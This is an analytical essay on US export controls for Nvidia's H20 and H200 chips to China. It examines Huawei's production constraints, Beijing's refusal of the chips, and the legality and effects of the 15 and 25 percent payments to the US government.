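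Allen admitted that the example was extreme, but it shows that a sale can bring in revenue and take business from a rival and still be a bad idea. It is also a reasonable guide to how a government treats a technology it considers strategic. It is less reliable as a prediction about chips, partly because chips are so hard to copy. Chinese engineers have had Nvidia chips to take apart for years, but a design is of limited use to SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's chips, without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Export controls have kept those machines out of China. Allen himself gave complexity as the main reason China had done better in solar equipment than in chipmaking equipment.

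The comparison also leaves out software, which is the core of the dependence argument. A company that leaves Nvidia has to rework the programs it has built on CUDA, whereas a navy can buy one foreign submarine and build the next at home. Allen himself reports that Google, even with heavy investment, needed two to three years to get real benefit from moving its work from Nvidia's chips to its own. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Huawei's own employees found its product "difficult and unstable to use". According to Allen's industry sources, DeepSeek thought Huawei's chips and software were years away from being a workable alternative.

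Developers did depend on Nvidia in early 2025, but less for running models than for training them. DeepSeek had reportedly found Huawei's Ascend 910C unattractive for training but about 60 percent as good as Nvidia's H100 for running models, and was adapting its models to run on Ascend chips. It was also unusually well equipped to switch from Nvidia, because its engineers already wrote some of their instructions for Nvidia chips at a level below CUDA. The Chinese developers most able to improve Huawei's software may therefore be among the least dependent on Nvidia's software.

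### What limits Huawei's output

Nvidia sales would take business from Huawei only if Huawei had chips it could not sell. In March 2025, Huawei's more obvious problem was getting enough chips made. Allen's sources said that SMIC was producing about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into individual pieces called dies. Each wafer held about 80 dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, of which only about 20 percent, or 16, were fully functional. The Financial Times had reported 40 percent, which Allen's sources disputed.

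SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At 16 good dies each, that would give 800,000 dies a month if SMIC made nothing else. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about a quarter of units failed during assembly, so SMIC's output would yield roughly 300,000 working 910Cs a month, or 3.6 million a year. Allen thought it unlikely that SMIC would devote all this capacity to AI chips, since Huawei also needed processors for phones and other equipment, but he still expected a dramatic increase.

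The increase was much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory for this reason. A lack of wafers does not seem to explain the shortfall. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, close to what Allen's sources had expected.

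Foreign parts also account for much of what Huawei did produce. Allen reported that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. SemiAnalysis later put the number at over 2.9 million and found that Huawei was using them in production in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder. This fits Allen's view that access to foreign factories matters most, but it also means that Huawei evaded the controls he credits with restraining it on a large scale.

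| 2026 estimates by Epoch AI | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. These estimates are uncertain. Measured in chips of equal computing speed, CNAS's figure for all Chinese producers together was less than half of Epoch AI's for Huawei alone. By either estimate, Chinese production is small compared with Nvidia's.

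Huawei is so short of memory that it can probably sell every chip it makes, at least while Beijing steers buyers towards it. If so, Castro's argument that Nvidia's sales come at Huawei's expense mostly fails for now. Competition from the H200 could still lower Huawei's prices and leave fewer developers working on Huawei's CANN software, and it would matter more once Chinese memory production catches up. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, some of which would presumably have gone to Nvidia in an open market.

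There is also some evidence from a period when Nvidia could sell freely within the export limits. Nvidia's Chinese revenue was $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and Allen presumed that most of it came from the H20. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends in 2024, and expected it to ship about 805,000 in 2025. Huawei might have grown faster without the H20, but competition from roughly a million H20s clearly did not stop its growth.

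### Beijing's refusal

The dependence argument assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies buy the chips if Washington does. Beijing began to undermine that assumption almost as soon as the H20 came back. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged security risks in the chip, and ITIF says the government banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products in September. Beijing then blocked H200 imports in January 2026.

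ITIF took the September ban as proof that the earlier American restrictions had been doing what China wanted. ITIF may be right about what Beijing wants, but this is a poor argument for sales, because lifting the American restrictions will not keep Chinese developers on CUDA if Beijing itself keeps Nvidia out. ITIF wanted the administration to press for market access in trade talks, which would mean persuading Beijing to give up a goal that Allen thought no American policy could change.

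Sacks acknowledged within days of the H200 announcement that China appeared to be rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Derek Scissors, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, was harsher about those still making the case a year later. In *US-China*, Scissors (2026) wrote that Huang and others "utterly fail to grasp" Xi Jinping's intention to make China less dependent on the world. The article's subtitle, "You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab", is a reply to Lutnick's remark.

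Despite Beijing's general refusal, Chinese officials were reportedly willing to allow some H200s for training, where Huawei is weakest, but wanted Chinese processors used for inference. This fits Allen's submarine example fairly well, because a government that wanted foreign chips only until its own were good enough would do much the same.

But the refusal also reduced the harm that Allen and other critics had feared, because H200s sitting in Hong Kong can't train Chinese models. Critics can't fairly use the refusal to dismiss the benefits of the sales and then count the dangers as though all the chips had arrived. Likewise, if supporters say the policy was harmless because China took so few chips, they have to accept that the sales took very little business from Huawei.

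Chinese developers still use Nvidia's products, though. At the December 2026 hearing, as Hendrix records, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on AI models. Remote access, smuggled chips and the weaker graphics cards that Chinese companies still buy all keep programmers on CUDA, so some of the dependence that Lutnick wanted exists without H200 licences. Because China has these other sources of computing power, it gave up less than the number of licensed chips Beijing turned away suggests.

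### Disagreement among CSIS authors

During the Biden administration, James A. Lewis, who directed the Strategic Technologies Program at CSIS, reached a different conclusion from Allen's. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he argued that the United States should sell China chips but not the technology to make them. He thought restrictions on chipmaking equipment had set China back by years, while restrictions on chips had only sped up its efforts to build its own industry.

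Lewis cited earlier controls that had backfired. When the United States restricted exports of satellites and their components, European manufacturers developed their own suppliers and American companies permanently lost market share. Limits on encryption software also helped foreign competitors until Washington lifted them. In both cases customers had competitive alternatives, whereas Chinese buyers of AI chips have mainly had Huawei, which has struggled to make enough. Lewis also thought that people who feared China using advanced chips for AI misunderstood the technology, a view that is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's complaints about the chip bans.

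But his distinction between chips and the means of making them exposes a gap in Allen's argument. The 2020 restrictions stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips but did not stop Nvidia from selling to China. Someone could accept Allen's whole account of Huawei's setback and still support H200 sales, as long as Washington kept Huawei from getting access to foreign factories, equipment and memory. Allen himself called the controls on manufacturing equipment the most important. So his case against selling the H200 rests mainly on what Chinese AI developers could do with it, and much less on what the sale would do for Huawei.

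Charles Wessner argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report published in September 2026, that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wanted the government to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home. Allen would agree with much of this, since he has never claimed that controls could do more than slow China down. But he advised the senators to make self-reliance as expensive and complicated as possible for China, and he mentioned American investment mainly to show how large it already was, with five companies expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026.

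## The 15 percent and 25 percent payments to the US government

Trump also wanted the US government to earn money from the chip sales. Companies had never been able to pay to avoid an export control, however much revenue the control cost them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump’s unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks* (2025). Opponents of the sales objected to the payments, and so did some supporters.

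### How the two payments work

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, described the payment as part of a deal to secure export licences. Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He said he had first asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang had talked him down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* (2025).

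Trump and Huang also bargained over the H200 payment. Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that Trump had opened at 50 percent. Huang suggested 15 percent and accepted 25, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). The legal form of the payment was still a matter of rumour at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the day after Trump announced the H200 decision.

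Under the H20 deal, Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from each sale. The government appears never to have published a regulation to put this into effect.

For the H200, the government charges a 25 percent import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing. It is due even if the chips never reach the Chinese customer. The duty is based on the value declared to customs, which may be lower than the price the customer pays.

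### What the government received

Neither the government nor Nvidia appears to have published the amount paid under either arrangement, but Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Yield on $1 billion | $150 million | $250 million |
| Nvidia's reported sales | About $50 million, quarter to October 2025 | $2.4 billion, quarter to October 2026 |
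| Implied payment | About $7.5 million | About $600 million |

The H20 deal had looked likely to raise much more. Before the April 2025 licence requirement, Nvidia had expected to sell $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer calculated that the government's share of those sales would have been $1.1 billion.

The H200 duty can't have raised much before the summer of 2026, because exports were still "minimal" in mid-July, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

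The $600 million estimate assumes that all of the $2.4 billion came from H200s and that Nvidia declared their full price. The figure could be much higher, because duty would also have been due on any H200s that passed through the United States and are now waiting in Hong Kong. According to Cameron, files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. At $25,000 each, the duty on all of them would be about $3.6 billion. The approvals cover slightly fewer chips than the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong, so that report may be a little high.

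### What Allen said about the payments

Allen discussed the 15 percent deal for about 20 minutes in an episode of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* listed under 14 August 2025. The published notes, titled *Trump's AI Chip Licensing Deal, AI Spending Bubble Concerns*, include the deal's national security implications as a topic but give none of his conclusions, so his view of the 15 percent payment is not on the written record.

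Allen commented in the press that month on whether to sell China more advanced high-bandwidth memory, rather than on the fee. He told the Financial Times that selling it would "help Huawei make better AI chips so that they can replace Nvidia", as quoted in *Trump strikes “wild” deal making US firms pay 15% tax*. Scott Kennedy, another CSIS expert, criticised the fee in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He expected executives in many industries to be asking whether the government could do the same to them.

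In CSIS's podcast of 22 January 2026, Allen pointed out that the Constitution bans taxes on exports, so officials had to find a legal way to collect the 25 percent payment the president had already decided on. He guessed that they would charge it as a fee for checking the chips, since a government may charge for a service.

He was right that the check was important to the scheme, but the government chose an import duty instead of a fee. An independent laboratory does the testing, so under a fee the government would have been charging for a service that someone else provided.

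In that discussion, Allen explained the payment more than he criticised it. His case against the sales does not depend on the payment.

### Is it legal?

The payments face a second legal obstacle besides the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the chip controls, bars the government from charging fees for export licences. Peter Harrell, a former White House economic official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR (2025) that this fee ban seemed to provide a basis for a legal challenge. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), Derek Scissors questioned whether the deal was constitutional.

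The Constitution bans taxes on goods exported "from any State", but the government could have argued that this doesn't cover Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan. An H20 could travel to China without entering the United States. That argument wouldn't apply to the ban on licence fees. The government could have called the payment voluntary, but that is hard to believe when the payment secured a licence.

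Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs, but Harrell doubted that they would challenge a deal they had just accepted. Shareholders could have sued over the lost revenue, though they might have preferred some sales in China to none.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attended a closed interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on 2 December 2026. Meeks said afterwards that Teter had at first objected to the arrangement and that the administration then wrote rules to get round the Constitution, according to Raw Story's *Stunning Trump scheme to profit from chips scandal unveiled behind closed doors* (2026). The Intellectualist's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (2026) identifies the workaround as the 25 percent tariff.

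Meeks is a political opponent describing a private interview. The Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), does not mention the payment. But Meeks's account fits the timing, since the tariff came five weeks after Trump announced the percentage.

The tariff formally avoids both bans, because the Constitution allows import duties and a customs payment is not technically a licence fee. It is probably safer legally than the service charge Allen expected. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government could not apply a harbour tax to exports, because the tax depended on the value of the cargo and not on the services the exporter used. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's price for testing it would have had the same problem.

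The duty also has a legal weakness. The chips enter the United States only because the export rule requires testing there, and then they leave for China, so someone could argue that the duty is in effect an export tax. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and the companies best placed to sue have again accepted the terms.

### Does the payment reduce the risk?

Chatham House objected in *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) that a 15 percent levy does nothing to ease the security concerns. $1 billion buys 40,000 H200s at $25,000 each, and those chips can train the same models whether the government receives $250 million or nothing. A charge might reduce sales a little if Nvidia raised its prices to cover it, but Nvidia makes enough on each chip to absorb the cost.

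Trump answered that selling the H20 would do no harm because Chinese companies had already matched it. Chatham House also doubted that the chips would make a major difference, though Lennart Heim thought the H20 was still very good for inference. If the H20 was harmless, the government had little security reason to require a licence for it, and the payment was simply a tax.

The much faster H200 is harder to call harmless. Measures in the January 2026 rule, such as the cap on volume and the checks on buyers, might reduce the risk, but they would work just as well without a duty.

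The administration also argued that the public should share in the gains when American companies succeed abroad. This is a reasonable argument about who should get the money, since a licence that few companies can obtain is valuable, and governments charge for other valuable permissions, such as oil leases and radio frequency licences. But a government should decide whether drilling is acceptable before it auctions a lease, and critics complain that Trump negotiated permission and price together.

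ITIF supported the H200 sales but opposed the fee. This fits its wider case, because a fee takes away some of the revenue that the sales were supposed to bring American chipmakers. Nvidia has lost little, since even $600 million is only about half a percent of its revenue in the same quarter.

### Are the controls for sale?

A payment might also change how the government makes its next decision. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration was putting national security restrictions "up for sale". Evan Feigenbaum, a former George W. Bush administration official, made the same complaint to Quartz. Politicians from both parties also objected. Gordon (2025) reported in *U.S.-China chip war* that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, worried about the precedent.

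The payments could tempt the government. Huang told House members that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25 percent share of that would be $25 billion, though that is less than 1 percent of federal revenue.

Some later events support the critics. Within four months of the 15 percent deal, Trump approved sales of a much stronger chip in return for a larger share. Huang has since said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips. Trump has also said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give it a financial interest in everything the company sells.

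According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's interview, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter a draft of the security conditions for the H200 in early 2026. Teter shared it with Chinese buyers including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented their position on a call with several US government agencies. This shows that the terms were open to negotiation, but not that the companies gained influence because of the payment. Meeks also alleged that the administration had asked Nvidia for $25 million towards Trump's ballroom, which would be separate from a duty paid to the government.

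Other evidence suggests that payment alone is not enough to secure a licence. Nvidia still can't sell Blackwell chips to China, even though Huang is willing to pay, and BIS tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026. Officials also gave reasons besides the payment for approving the H200, including Huawei's progress. The money may have made approval easier, but there is no proof that Trump would have refused without it.

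### What allies might do

The payments could also make it harder for the United States to persuade allies to restrict their own exports. Gordon reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, warned that the deal signaled to allies that American security was negotiable for a fee. Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues (2025) discussed the same danger on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

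Washington needs this cooperation most for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government controls exports by ASML, and Japan also has important equipment makers. Both governments have restricted sales to China, partly because the United States asked them to. They could now ask why their companies should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia sells to China and the US government takes a quarter of the price. They could also approve more sales and charge a fee themselves.

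That would be a serious problem according to Allen's account of Huawei, because he considers the equipment controls the most important. A few more chipmaking machines for Huawei's manufacturers could matter for longer than a shipment of H200s.

Allies might resent the H200 sales even if the US government took no money, since an American company would still be selling to China while their own companies could not. The payment makes the American position harder to defend, because US officials are asking other countries to accept losses for the sake of security while their own government profits from an exception. The effect is difficult to measure, because a reluctant ally could take longer to agree to the next American request, or license more repairs on machines already in China, without openly abandoning its controls.
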